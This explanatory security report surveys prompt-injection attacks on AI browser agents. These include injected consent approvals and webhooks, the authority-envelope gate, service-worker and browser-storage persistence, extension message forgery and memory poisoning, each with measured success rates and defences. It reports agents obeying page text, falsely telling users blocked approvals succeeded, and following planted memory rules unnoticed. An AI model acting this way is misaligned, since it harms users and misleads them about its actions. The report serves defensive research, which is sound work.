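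The 100% success rate also depends on the model and the note, and the main test used one clearly worded note in each scenario. In further tests on an earlier version of the pages, Haiku 4.5 approved the access in 10 of 10 runs and the older GPT-5.4 in 4 of 10. When Hossen used a less direct note in small print, Haiku approved the access in 4 of 10 runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

Other tests have produced much lower rates. WASP is a set of simulated attacks on web agents, and some of its goals also grant access to an account. When Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) repeated WASP for *CELLMATE*, the attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against four other models. One likely reason is the number of steps. Agents in WASP often start to follow an injection but fail to finish, whereas Hossen's attacks needed only one button press or one short form. Many real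 consent screens are just as short.

Hossen ran all the sites on one computer. The server had no login step and treated every request as coming from a signed-in user. It recorded approvals but gave no real access to anyone. Hossen did not test services that require a password, a second factor or an administrator's approval before they grant access, and these safeguards might stop the attack. The study covers only one agent framework. Newer models may resist better, as Claude Sonnet 5 did against revised injections in the BrowseSafe++ tests.

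### Telling the model the rule

Hossen tried an obvious remedy by telling Haiku 4.5 in its prompt that page text was untrusted and that only the user's original task could permit an approval. Hossen also instructed the agent to refuse unrelated requests for access and still finish the summary.

The attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. In the other three, the agent never tried to approve the access. The instruction also interfered slightly with legitimate approvals, as the agent completed only 9 of 10 tasks in which the user had asked for the approval. These figures are rough because each test had only ten runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate is about 35% to 93%.

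On the earlier version of the pages, only 1 attack in 10 succeeded, which made the same instruction seem far more effective than it was. Those pages contained clues that a real attacker would leave out. Their addresses named each party's role, their code marked the note as untrusted, and the consent page used the standard OAuth terms that appear in the instruction. Hossen changed all of these together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

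### The authority envelope gate

Hossen's alternative is a check on the server that receives the request. The check represents each request for access as a tuple, a fixed list of values. For an approval, the values are the client (the application asking for access), the account and the scope (what the application may do in the account). For a webhook, the only value is the address.

The authority envelope is the set of tuples that the user's task permits. The gate accepts a request only if its tuple is in the envelope. The server receives the envelope before the agent opens its first page, so nothing on a page can add to it. If the user only asks for a summary, the envelope is empty and the gate rejects every approval.

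A CSRF token shows that the request came from the right form. The gate checks whether the user's task named the values in the form, a comparison that Tymshare's compiler lacked. The agent still has the whole session, however, and can do anything at addresses without a gate. A full capability system would give the agent only a credential for the one approval the user wanted.

In the most informative test, the user asked the agent to approve access to an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the consent page requested access to the similarly named Billing Workspace.

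| Part of the tuple | What the task permits | What the page requests | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Billing Export Helper | Billing Export Helper | Yes |
| Account | Billing Workspace Archive | Billing Workspace | No |
| Scope | The scope of the pending request | The same | Yes |

One value differs, so the requested tuple is not in the envelope. Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate rejected it each time. A rule that checked only the client would have allowed the approval. GPT-5.5 noticed the difference in all eight runs and did not press the button. A model can therefore make this comparison by itself, although Haiku 4.5 failed to.

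The gate stopped all 70 attempts in the attack runs. The agents were as easily misled as before and sent the request in every run. Many retried after a rejection, for a total of 103 requests. The gate also allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user's task named it.

Both results are weaker tests of the gate than they appear. The envelope was empty in all 70 attacks, so the gate only had to reject everything. The 70 rejections mainly show that the agent found no way around the gate, on a server that had no other route for its actions. The tasks in the 73 authorised runs followed set wordings. Hossen wrote some of the envelopes by hand, and a simple program extracted the values for the rest by matching those wordings. These runs show that the comparison works when the envelope is right, but not how often the envelope would be right for requests that people type themselves.

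The scope check was also incomplete, because the server confirmed that the agent had submitted the scope on the consent page but did not compare it with the user's task. In OAuth, the application chooses the scope it asks for, so an application that the user meant to approve could request far more access than it needs, and the gate as tested would accept the request. Hossen says a real envelope would have to specify the scope too.

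Rejecting a request at the server doesn't correct what the agent tells the user. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the gate stopped, the agent's final answer listed approving the access review as a next step. In two others, it said the approval had gone through. A user who followed the advice would grant the attacker access with their own click, and the gate would have no grounds for blocking it. Hossen therefore recommends that the service send its decision directly to the user, and that software treat the agent's summary as if it contained text from the page.

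### Who writes the envelope

People often use an agent because they don't want to work out the details. The user in the webhook scenario asked the agent to do the pending setup tasks, and probably did not know the address. With the gate, that task has an empty envelope, so the server rejects the registration even if the address is legitimate. The user then has to find the address and include it in a new request. Hossen did not measure how often the server would reject a legitimate address, because every address listed in the guides belonged to the attacker.

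If the agent filled in the missing address from the guide, the original problem would return, because the address would again come from the page. A separate model could write the envelope from the user's request alone. Hostile page text could not affect that model, but the model could still misinterpret the request.

Meng and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with CELLMATE, a browser extension that checks each request an agent's browser sends against a set of policies. The website's developers or other trusted parties write the policies in advance, and a model picks the ones a task needs. In tests on 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each picked exactly the right set more than 94% of the time in every category.

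The models did less well when they also had to supply values, such as a maximum price. On 32 such shopping tasks, the share with both the right policies and values ranged from 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 97% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are more relevant to an authority envelope, which consists entirely of such values. They may be optimistic, because the researchers rewrote the tasks to include realistic limits and to say clearly which site to use.

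Some of the errors made the policy too narrow, as when a model allowed the agent to create a list but not to rename it. The user would see the task fail and could try again. Errors that make the policy too broad are harder to notice because the task succeeds, and the extra permission remains available to an attacker for the rest of the session. CELLMATE shows the user the chosen policies before the agent starts, which gives them a chance to catch either kind of error. It grants no access when a request is too vague to interpret.

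Even a correct envelope can't limit everything. It suits actions with a few values that the user can name beforehand, such as an account, an address or a price. But a user who asks the agent to write a forum comment doesn't know the text in advance. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that if a policy allows comments, their system doesn't check their content. An attacker could therefore get the agent to post something harmful in the thread without breaking the policy.

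### Whether services would adopt it

To run the gate, a service has to recognise that an agent is controlling the session and receive the envelope through a channel that web pages cannot write to. Shapira and colleagues suggest a protocol for agents to label their own actions, and Hossen cites several proposals for agent identity that could carry the envelope. But an agent that did not identify itself would look like an ordinary user, so a service that applied the gate only to declared agents would let its requests through.

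The service also has to put a gate on every address that can grant access. If it misses one, an attacker can direct the agent there. Meng and colleagues similarly had to catalogue 51 operations by hand for GitLab, a site for managing software projects. They expect websites to publish and maintain such catalogues, as many already do with rules for search engines and scripts. Developers would have to update the catalogue whenever the site changed.

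Valsorda says the main problem with CSRF tokens is that developers must add them to every form. An attempt to make browsers apply the Lax setting by default mostly failed because it broke too many sites, especially those that let people log in through another company's account. The header he recommends is less work for developers, since browsers add it automatically and a framework can check it for the whole site. An envelope is harder to automate this way because it changes with each task and its contents come from the user's conversation with the agent.

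Adoption is most likely where one organisation controls both the agent and the service, such as a company that runs agents on its own internal software. It can pass the envelope directly to the service and require its agents to identify themselves. Webhooks are easier to protect than approvals. A webhook's address is in the request, so the user's browser or a company's network could compare it with the task without the service's help. An approval's client and account details may exist only on the service's server, in which case only the service can reliably compare them with the task.

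Until services do this, the user can run the agent without their logins. Trail of Bits recommends that agents open pages in a separate browser with none of the user's cookies, and that the user log in again there when a task requires it. Logging in to a site would restore the risk there.

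## Browser storage and service workers as places where an attack persists

An attack persists if its harm outlasts the visit that caused it. With the 2007 Gmail filter or a forged webhook, the lasting change is on the service's server, where the service's staff can find and remove it.

Browsers keep data on the user's computer between visits. Sites use this storage for login tokens, preferences and copies of pages, and agents that run as extensions use it for conversation histories. Researchers have shown that attackers can use browser storage to make attacks on ordinary websites persist, but the published evidence on browser agents is mostly about theft of the stored data.

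### What a browser keeps

| Storage | Who can write | Who can read | How long it lasts | What clears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | The site's server and scripts, and sometimes related subdomains | The site's server, and its scripts unless the site forbids it | Until an expiry date or the end of the browsing session | Expiry, the site, or the user clearing site data |
| Local storage | Scripts from the same origin | Scripts from the same origin | No fixed limit | The site, or the user clearing site data |
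| IndexedDB, a database inside the browser | Scripts from the same origin | Scripts from the same origin | No fixed limit | The site, or the user clearing site data |
| Cache that a site manages for offline use | Pages and service workers from the same origin | Pages and service workers from the same origin | No fixed limit | The site, or the user clearing site data |
| Service worker, a script that can answer page requests | A page from the same origin registers it, and it may import code from elsewhere | It sees requests from the pages it controls | Until something removes it, though the browser stops it when idle | The site, or the user through the browser's settings |
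| An extension's own storage | The extension, including by default the scripts it adds to pages | The same | No fixed limit | The extension, or the user uninstalling it |

The same-origin policy normally confines a site's storage to that site, so a script on the forum can write only to the forum's own local storage. The forum's owner gains little from this, because they can change its pages at any time. Storage is more useful to an attacker who briefly manages to run a script on someone else's site and wants the effect to last.

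Browsers confine cookies less strictly, tying them to a domain rather than an origin, as Steffens, Rossow and colleagues explain in *Don't Trust The Locals* (2019). One subdomain can therefore set cookies for the whole domain, and the unencrypted version of a site can set them for the encrypted version.

An extension has its own storage, separate from any website's, and can use it on every page where it runs. If the extension is an agent, its storage can hold data from many sites at once.

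### Stored data that runs as code

In the familiar persistent form of cross-site scripting, an attacker's code is stored in the site's database and the server sends it to every visitor. Steffens and colleagues studied a version in which the code is stored in one visitor's browser. For example, a site might save the address of the page where a visitor started in the browser, then insert it into another page without checking it. If an attacker has replaced the address with code, the browser runs that code whenever the visitor returns to a page that uses the stored value.

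The attacker has to reach each victim's browser separately, but the site's operator is less likely to notice because nothing appears in the central database.

In May 2018, Steffens and colleagues crawled about three million addresses on the 5,000 most popular domains, using a browser modified to track where stored data ended up. Of these domains, 1,946 used data from cookies or local storage to build part of a page, run a script or choose which script to load. The researchers then put test code in the stored values and reloaded the pages. The code ran on 418 domains, about 8% of the 5,000.

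That count assumes an attacker who can already write anything into the victim's storage. Someone who controlled an unencrypted connection, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, could have done so on 293 of the domains. An attacker who could only lure the victim to a web address would also have needed a second flaw on the same site, which reduced the number to 65. The lower figure better indicates what a hostile web page can do. Both are minimum estimates because the crawler did not log in anywhere.

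Developers can fix these flaws by changing their websites' code. On 214 domains the stored data was plain text, which developers could make safe by encoding it before inserting it into a page. The hardest cases were 90 sites that stored scripts on purpose, mostly to load faster. For these, Steffens and colleagues recommended service workers, which run separately from the page's scripts.

### Scripts that outlive the tab

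A service worker lets a web application work offline. The site installs it in the browser, which doesn't ask the user first. The service worker can then intercept the site's requests, answer them from the cache or the network, and change what the page receives.

*Master of Web Puppets* (Papadopoulos, Ilia and colleagues, 2018) describes MarioNet, a prototype that used service workers to take over visitors' computing power. After one visit to the attacker's site, the worker stayed in contact with the attacker's server and ran whatever tasks it received, such as guessing passwords or mining cryptocurrency. In one test, the researchers closed the tab and left the worker mining in Chrome for three days. The monitoring extensions they had installed recorded only the first request for the page.

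MarioNet normally stopped when the user closed the browser. To restart without another visit, it needed permission to send notifications, which Papadopoulos and colleagues say about 12% of users grant when asked.

Subramani, Jueckstock and colleagues (2021), in *Categorizing Service Worker Attacks and Mitigations*, rebuilt this attack and others and tested them on five browsers. Papadopoulos and colleagues had written that MarioNet exploited no browser flaw, but Subramani and colleagues could not fully reproduce it from the MarioNet paper alone. They succeeded after finding a discussion in which the developers of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome, Edge and Opera are built, attributed the attack to a bug. The bug let a worker keep running longer by repeatedly updating itself.

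Chrome 70, Opera 57 and Edge 80 limited this extra time to three minutes. The Chromium fix came before the MarioNet paper was formally published. Safari stopped a worker as soon as the user closed its site. According to a bug report, Firefox had a fix in version 70, but Subramani and colleagues still kept a worker running there for hours.

Browsers also restricted push messages, which a server can send to wake a worker. Chrome displays a notification if the worker doesn't show one, so the user may notice. Edge cancels a worker's subscription after three silent messages and Firefox after 15, but a Firefox worker could renew its registration before reaching the limit. Subramani and colleagues found a way to wake a worker without any visible sign in Chrome 93, Edge 93 and Opera 78. They withheld the details because Chromium's developers were still working on a fix.

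An attacker may also be able to take over a legitimate site's worker. In Firefox, an extension with permissions common among ad blockers could insert code into a site's worker while the browser was installing the worker. That code would keep running after the user removed the extension, until the site updated the worker. Mozilla's developers confirmed the flaw in 2021 and were discussing a fix when the paper appeared. Sites also import code from companies that manage their notifications, which gives those companies the worker's full powers. Browsers placed no default limit on such imports.

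To find out whether stricter rules would break legitimate sites, Subramani and colleagues identified 5,918 popular sites with service workers and monitored 1,750 of them for three days each. In 99% of cases, a worker ran for no more than five minutes at a time. The longest run lasted 22 minutes, on a site that sent many notifications. A five-minute limit would therefore have affected few legitimate workers, at least among sites that don't require a login.

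These browser results all date from 2021 or earlier, and none of the attacks involved a language model. They show that code can remain in a browser after a single visit, but not that an agent would later read and obey text from that code.

### What agents keep in their own storage

Lee and colleagues presented the closest study of agents' storage at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They tested two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions, mostly chosen in October 2025.

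Modern browsers run each website in a separate process, a protection called site isolation. An attacker who exploits a flaw to take over one site's process still can't read another site's data. Agents complicate this because they work on many sites. A typical agentic extension has a background part, which communicates with the language model and runs in its own process. It also adds a small script to each page, which runs in the page's process. The script and the background part exchange messages through the browser.

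An attacker who takes over the page's process can forge messages that appear to come from the extension's script. Lee and colleagues used forged messages in two attacks. In one, they sent a prompt, which the agent treated as though the user had typed it. In the other, they requested data from the agent's storage.

| Product and version | Followed forged prompts | Data read from storage |
|---|---|---|
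| BrowserOS 0.28.1 | Yes | API key |
| Vibe 0.1.8 | Yes | API key |
| Nanobrowser 0.1.12 | Yes | API key, chat history |
| Sider 5.21.1 | Yes | API key, chat history, email address |
| Eko 3.1.1 | Yes | API key, chat history |
| Magical 3.117.1 | Yes | Name, email address |
| WebPilot 0.10.0730 | No | API key, chat history |
| HARPA AI 11.4.0 | Yes | API key, chat history |
| Bardeen 3.36.0 | Yes | Name, email address |

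WebPilot resisted the forged prompts because it only reads and summarises pages, but it still leaked its stored data. BrowserOS and Vibe did not reveal chat history through the storage attack, but a forged prompt could make them use past conversations.

In all the storage tests, Lee and colleagues only read data, so the study demonstrates theft but not the planting of text for an agent to read later. Theft can still do lasting harm, because a stolen API key works until the user revokes it and the attacker keeps any stolen conversation. In one demonstration, the attack read a Nanobrowser conversation about finding job candidates, then had the agent write a convincing recruitment email with a malicious link and send it from the user's own Gmail account.

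### Why the agents trusted the page's process

Lee and colleagues trace the attacks to two mistakes. The agents' background parts did not check where a prompt came from, because developers assumed only the agent's own panel would send one. The background parts also let requests from the page's process read everything in storage, even though that process handles untrusted content.

HARPA AI's developers chose a safer kind of storage but still made the second mistake. They kept the extension's data in IndexedDB under its own origin, where scripts on a web page can't reach it directly. But they also built a message channel that fetched entries on request, and the attack used that channel.

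The first of the paper's four guidelines is to check the origin of every message that contains a prompt and accept only messages from the agent's own panel. This works even when an attacker controls the page's process, because the browser's main process records each message's origin and the attacker can't change that record.

The second guideline is to block scripts on web pages from using an extension's local storage. Chrome allows this access by default, but developers can restrict it to the extension's trusted parts. A page script that needs a stored value should request it from the extension's background part, which returns only items on a short list, such as the user's colour theme.

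The third is to send as little information as possible to the page's process. Sider let its page scripts read the user's API key to check whether a model was available, though the background part could have done this itself.

The fourth guideline is to ensure that the agent's actions still match what the user asked for, which also covers ordinary prompt injection. Lee and colleagues built a safeguard that plans the task without using the page's content and has a second model check each action against the plan. It cut the success rate of injected instructions from 89% to zero in BrowserOS and from 52% to zero in Nanobrowser. The injected instructions were only to open a web address, and the researchers did not revise them to get past the new safeguard. With the safeguard, BrowserOS completed 14% of ordinary tasks instead of 20%, because some plans went wrong without the page's content.

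### How much the attacker needs first

The attacks assume that the attacker can already run arbitrary code in the process that displays their page, which requires a serious flaw in the browser itself. Text on a page isn't enough. Lee and colleagues achieved this on an older version of Chromium, 130.0.6723.160, using two flaws that were already public. The conference's reviewers listed this requirement as a concern, since an attacker facing an up-to-date browser would have to find or obtain an unpatched flaw.

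Lee and colleagues reply that such flaws are common. From January 2023 to December 2025, Chrome had an average of at least one flaw every two months that let attackers run code in its page process. In an ordinary browser, an attacker would usually need another flaw to get from there to other sites, but a vulnerable agent removes that need because it already has access to them.

Slow updates make the assumption more realistic for some products. Trail of Bits reports that many agentic browsers run on Chromium versions that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker could use a publicly known flaw against those browsers. This risk is lower for an extension in a regularly updated copy of Chrome.

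BrowserOS addressed the reported problems, while the other developers had not responded when the paper went to press. But BrowserOS also changed its design after the report, which made an easier attack possible. The new version sends the user's prompts to a small server program on the same computer. Lee and colleagues confirmed that an ordinary hostile page could send its own prompts to that program without taking over a process. This attack closely resembles classic request forgery, with the agent's own software as the target.

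Anthropic's Chrome extension had a similar weakness. According to Koi's *ShadowPrompt*, the extension accepted prompts from any address under claude.ai, and a component at one of those addresses had a scripting flaw. A hostile page could load the component in an invisible frame and use it to send the extension a prompt. Koi reported the problem on 26 December 2025. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic released a fix that makes the extension accept prompts only from the exact claude.ai origin. The first guideline covers both weaknesses, and in both cases the attacker needed much less than in the main experiments.

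### Can stored text attack the agent again?

As of early December 2026, there is no known published demonstration of an attack that uses text in a site's browser storage, or a page altered by a service worker, to inject instructions into a browser agent on a later visit. Such an attack may exist unpublished or in a report that is hard to find. The studies of web storage did not test agents, and writing to storage was not tested in the study of agents' storage.

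In the nearest experiment, *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) changed the stored context of two web agents, Browser Use and Agent-E, and the agents followed the altered version. Warnings in the prompt that had stopped simple injections from web pages did not prevent this. They write that an attacker might make such changes through poorly protected storage on the user's device, compromised extensions or outside cloud services, but their experiments assume that the attacker can already write to the stored context. In Agent-E, the altered plan also lasts only for the current task. Memory that a provider keeps in the user's account is a separate target, and attackers have reached it in other ways.

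Trail of Bits describes two attacks on agentic browsers as persistent, and neither depends on a site's local storage or a service worker. One uses a hostile Instagram message, which stays on Instagram's servers. The other adds unwanted entries to the user's browsing history, which stay in the browser, and some agents can read excerpts of that history. Trail of Bits does not report that the added entries later misled an agent. It describes harm to the user, whose history might show visits to illegal sites.

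Unit 42 has found browser extensions that store an identifier in extension storage, cookies and local storage. If the user deletes one copy, the extensions recreate it from the others. The identifier also reaches the user's other devices through their Chrome profile. Although it is not an instruction to an agent, the case shows that clearing one kind of storage may not remove what an extension has left behind.

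Attackers may have little reason to use browser storage against agents. A hostile forum comment lasts until someone deletes it, reaches every agent that reads the thread, and requires only a forum account. Text in local storage would affect one browser, and the attacker would usually have to find a flaw in the forum's code to put it there. The main advantage of local storage would be that moderators could not see or delete the text.

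The separate browser that Trail of Bits recommends for agents would also limit this risk by keeping the agent away from the local storage and history in the user's everyday browser. Deleting the separate browser's data after each task would also remove anything a hostile site had stored there, but the user would have to log in again each time.

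## Poisoned agent memory and chat history

Many agents keep notes about their users, such as a preferred airline or the name of a bank, and read them in later sessions. An attacker who gets text into those notes can influence the agent long after the user has closed the hostile page. The agent's software routinely puts these notes into the model's input, whereas text in browser storage reaches a model only if some program passes it on.

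### Conversation, history and memory

The current conversation is everything the model receives during one session, including the pages it has read. Saved chat history is the record of earlier sessions. Long-term memory is a set of separate entries the agent or the user has chosen to keep. The model reads all three as text, in the same input as the user's latest request.

ChatGPT has separate settings for drawing on saved memories and past chats. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, so a planted memory looks like something the user asked for. OpenAI's Atlas browser also had browser memories, which OpenAI described as an optional feature for remembering details from the user's web browsing.

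| What is kept | Usual location | How it reaches the model | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The running session | At every step | Ending the session, unless the service saves it |
| Saved chat history | The user's account | The agent's software searches or summarises it | Deleting the chats |
| Long-term memory | The user's account, or files that the agent keeps | Automatically, or when the agent searches for it | Deleting the entries and often their sources |
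| Browser storage | One browser | Only if a page or the agent's software passes it on | Clearing site data or removing the extension |

The locations can overlap. Several extensions that Lee and colleagues tested kept chat history in browser storage, and Patlan and colleagues note that applications often manage an agent's memory on the user's device or through a third party. Memory in a provider's account is available on the user's other devices and remains after the user clears the browser's data. For example, OpenAI says that resetting Atlas's browsing settings did not delete ChatGPT conversations.

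*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways text enters an agent's long-term memory. The agent may obey an explicit request to save something, which is the only one of the four that needs text resembling a command. It may follow a standing rule to save whatever seems useful, or summarise a long conversation before discarding the original. Some agents also turn a completed task into a procedure that they reuse.

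### Tainted Memories

In October 2025, LayerX disclosed an attack on ChatGPT that it called Tainted Memories. According to LayerX, when a user who is signed in to ChatGPT follows a link to a hostile page, the page uses CSRF to write hidden instructions to the user's ChatGPT memory. The next time the user prompts ChatGPT, the model reads those instructions and may act on them.

The first half of the attack is an ordinary web flaw that standard CSRF defences are designed to block, and exploiting it doesn't require a model to read the hostile page. The second half is prompt injection, because the model treats the attacker's text as if it came from the user. Fixing the CSRF flaw would close this route into memory, but the model could still follow an entry planted by another route.

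In LayerX's demonstration, the user asked ChatGPT to write a program, and the program included a step to fetch code from an outside server. LayerX describes this as remote code execution, though in this example the user would presumably have to run the program first. It says ChatGPT sometimes gave a mild warning or blocked the attempt. LayerX does not report a success rate and withheld the technical details needed to repeat the attack.

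LayerX, which sells browser security, also claimed when it presented the flaw that Atlas users were up to 90% more exposed to phishing. In its test of 103 attacks, Atlas stopped 5.8% and Microsoft's Edge stopped 53%, so the claim seems to refer to this difference. The test concerns how easily a user might reach a hostile page and doesn't measure how often a tainted memory works.

LayerX says it reported the flaw to OpenAI, but neither its own account nor The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025) includes a reply from OpenAI or mentions a fix. Hackread's *‘ChatGPT Tainted Memories’ Exploit Enables Command Injection in Atlas Browser* said at the time that OpenAI still had work to do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that Atlas no longer receives updates but does not show whether OpenAI fixed the flaw, which LayerX said affected ChatGPT users in any browser.

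### Memories planted by pages and links

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes a way to write to ChatGPT's memory without CSRF. The attack starts with text on a website, such as a comment below a news story. ChatGPT browses through a second model, SearchGPT, which cannot read the user's memories. Tenable still found that indirect prompt injection could insert memories that then helped to leak the user's other memories. Its advisory described the flaw as unpatched. A CSRF token would not help here, because the attack relies on prompt injection both to insert the memories and to carry out the later action.

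Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI services in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies meant to influence an assistant's memory. Most worked through buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt, which also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in areas such as health, finance and law, and one was a security vendor.

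Microsoft counted attempts and did not count how many assistants later gave biased advice. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several reported cases in its own Copilot. Still, these attempts are more significant than most of the pranks in the web scans because the sender had a commercial reason to want a lasting effect. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a site might also trust the site's comment section. If a forum's owner planted such a memory, the assistant could then trust a post by any member.

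### Planting, storage and later activation

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) calls this kind of attack cross-session stored prompt injection and divides it into four stages. The attacker's text enters a session (injection), some version of it remains afterwards (persistence), a later session loads it into the model's input (incorporation), and it changes what the agent says or does (activation). The stored version may be a summary with none of the original wording.

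To measure these stages, Xie and colleagues built 486 test cases about shopping, travel and finance. The agent had a memory, a file system and 14 tools, such as email, but it was not a browser agent. In each case, the researchers gave the agent a hostile request, ended the session and deleted the conversation. They then started a new session that kept only the stored data, and gave the agent a harmless request. They repeated each case three times with each of five models.

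Overall, 41.9% of attacks succeeded from start to finish. This is the product of three rates: how often the agent stored the text, how often it later loaded stored text, and how often loaded text had the intended effect. In the shopping results, models failed in different ways.

| Model | Stored | Loaded later | Took effect | Success from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
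| GPT-5-mini | 68.4% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 50.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 93.7% | 77.4% | 62.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |

GLM-5.1 often refused to store the text, but it always acted on text that it had stored and later loaded. Llama 3.1 8B stored almost everything but then often failed to act on it. A developer who saw only the last column might protect both models the same way, although GLM-5.1 needs protection mainly after storage and Llama mainly before it.

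Planted text always reached the model if it was in storage that the agent loaded automatically in every session. When the agent had to search its storage, only about half of the planted text reached the model, mostly because the agent never ran a search.

The 41.9% figure probably overstates the risk from a web page, because the agent received the hostile text as a request. A browser agent would find it on a page while working on something else.

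Xie and colleagues also tested four detectors, which caught between 0% and 14.8% of attacks when the text first arrived, and between 0.4% and 36.2% when it reappeared in the later session. PIGuard did best both times. Three of the four were small classifiers trained to recognise prompt injection, and none was designed for memory. They did not test the remedies that control what an agent may save or how it may use an entry.

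### Tests on browser tasks

*Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to everyday browsing. It uses copies of shopping, forum and classified-advertising sites from the WebArena and VisualWebArena test sets. In its example, an agent views a product page while shopping and saves a record of the visit to memory, including text that the seller planted. Later the user asks for game recommendations on Reddit. The agent retrieves the shopping record because it seems relevant, then posts a favourable review that the user never requested.

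The highest attack success rates were 32.5% for GPT-5-mini, 23.4% for GPT-5.2 and 19.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, across about 280 pairs of tasks. For the first two, the researchers had made the browser unreliable by dropping clicks, reversing scrolling and garbling typed text. The same attack on GPT-5-mini succeeded 3.6% of the time in a browser that worked normally.

Zou and colleagues describe this as exploiting the agent's frustration. However, the planted text in these tests told the agent to act only if it was having trouble, so a low rate in a working browser is partly by design. The unreliable browser also roughly doubled the number of steps, giving the agent more chances to follow the text. When the planted text imitated an urgent system message, GPT-5.2 was nearly as vulnerable without any disruption, at 22.3%.

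For a controlled comparison, the researchers supplied records that already contained the hostile text and matched them to later tasks on similar subjects. The rates therefore show how often an agent acts on such a record once given one, not how often an attack succeeds along the whole path from page to memory to action. The study also used complete records of past visits, not the summaries that many products keep, and it did not test defences.

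Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemVenom*, report success rates of up to 99.15% when they poison web agents' memories with text and images, but they assume that the attacker can insert entries directly.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested in *MemHarmBench* whether a page could get an entry into an agent's memory in the first place. They showed Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 5.5, a shopping page with a seller's image containing an instruction to remember to rank that seller first. The agent saved the rule in 52.5% of runs. In a new session without the page, it favoured the seller in 40.0% of all runs, compared with 2.5% after a clean image. The pages were artificial and the agent is mainly a programming tool, but the experiment covered both the planting of the rule and the later decision.

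In *MemHarmBench*'s main tests, agents that had saved a rule from outside content followed it in 59% to 76% of later tasks. In more than half of the cases, the agent followed the rule, completed the user's task and showed no unusual behaviour, so a user would have had little reason to look for a problem. These tests began with a task that asked the agent to adopt a working convention, so they are weaker evidence of how often agents save rules unprompted.

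### False facts without an instruction

Suppose a phishing page gives a false telephone number for the user's bank but contains no instructions for the agent. The agent reads the page while looking into a card payment and saves the number. A month later, the user asks the agent for the bank's number and calls the attacker.

In the closest published test, Dash and colleagues placed false but plausible facts in documents, emails and web content. One document described entering a password at an outside address as the normal way to stay on an office network. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, saved 8.33% of these facts, and another agent, Hermes, saved 64.50%. A later answer or action reflected the saved fact in 5.93% of cases on OpenClaw and 42.12% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 0.5% of the planted facts on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes were both saved and later reflected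 in an answer or action.

Hermes has a looser rule than OpenClaw for what to save, and it loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw has to search its memory. Dash and colleagues see these differences as the main reasons for the gap. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from the software around the model. For web browsing, the researchers supplied the content in a labelled block and told the agent not to trust it, so a real browser agent might behave differently.

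In the study by Xie and colleagues, attacks that planted false facts succeeded most often (73.6% of the time), followed by attempts to change the agent's actions (35.5%) and its preferences (6.8%). An agent asked for a telephone number has little reason to reject the only one it has, but a planted preference competes with the user's latest request.

It is debatable whether the false number is prompt injection. The user asks for the bank's number, and the attacker supplies only a false answer. A model that could separate instructions from data perfectly would still give the wrong number. By the usual definition of indirect prompt injection, the case is therefore memory poisoning but not injection. Microsoft counts both unauthorised instructions and false "facts" as memory poisoning.

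Arguably, the agent did follow an instruction, its developer's rule to save useful information. The attacker exploited that rule without changing it, by giving the agent false information to save. The agent also drops the context when it saves an entry. "A page I visited gave this as the bank's number" may be true, but the agent stores "this is the bank's number". Some advertising prompts that Microsoft found combine the two kinds of attack, with an instruction to remember followed by a paragraph of sales claims.

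Dash and colleagues tested four prompt injection defences, and all of them caught fewer attacks when the text contained no obvious command. A detector cannot determine from the text alone, for example, that a telephone number belongs to someone else. The best defence, PromptArmor, detected 84.44% of attacks with an obvious command and 42.50% of those without. After the researchers retrained PIGuard on memory attacks, it detected both kinds at nearly the same rate, but it caught fewer than half of either, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.33% to 5.33%.

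### Remedies for poisoned memory

The most direct defense against the false number is to record where each memory came from. If the entry lists the phishing site as its source, the agent's software can refuse to present the number as the bank's, or can check it against the bank's own site. Dash and colleagues recommend such records, along with rules that distrust or isolate entries from untrusted sources, but they did not test these defenses.

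Agents rewrite their memories, which makes it hard to keep a record of where each entry came from. A summary may combine the user's words with text from three sites, and it would need to list every source. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found that planted text spread in all five memory systems tested. An agent that acts on a poisoned entry may save a record of what it did, which repeats the attacker's claim as the agent's own experience. Each such record would also need to include the original entry's source. For Tainted Memories, the service would also have to record how the entry arrived, because a forged request appears to come from the user.

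Adding the source as a note for the model to read would probably not be enough. In one experiment, *MemHarmBench* changed the field specifying where a planted rule applied, so that it conflicted with the record the agent was working on. Agents kept and followed the rule less often, but when they kept it, they still followed it in about 63% to 67% of cases. Although the field described the rule's scope, not its source, the result suggests that software should enforce such labels instead of relying on the model to follow them.

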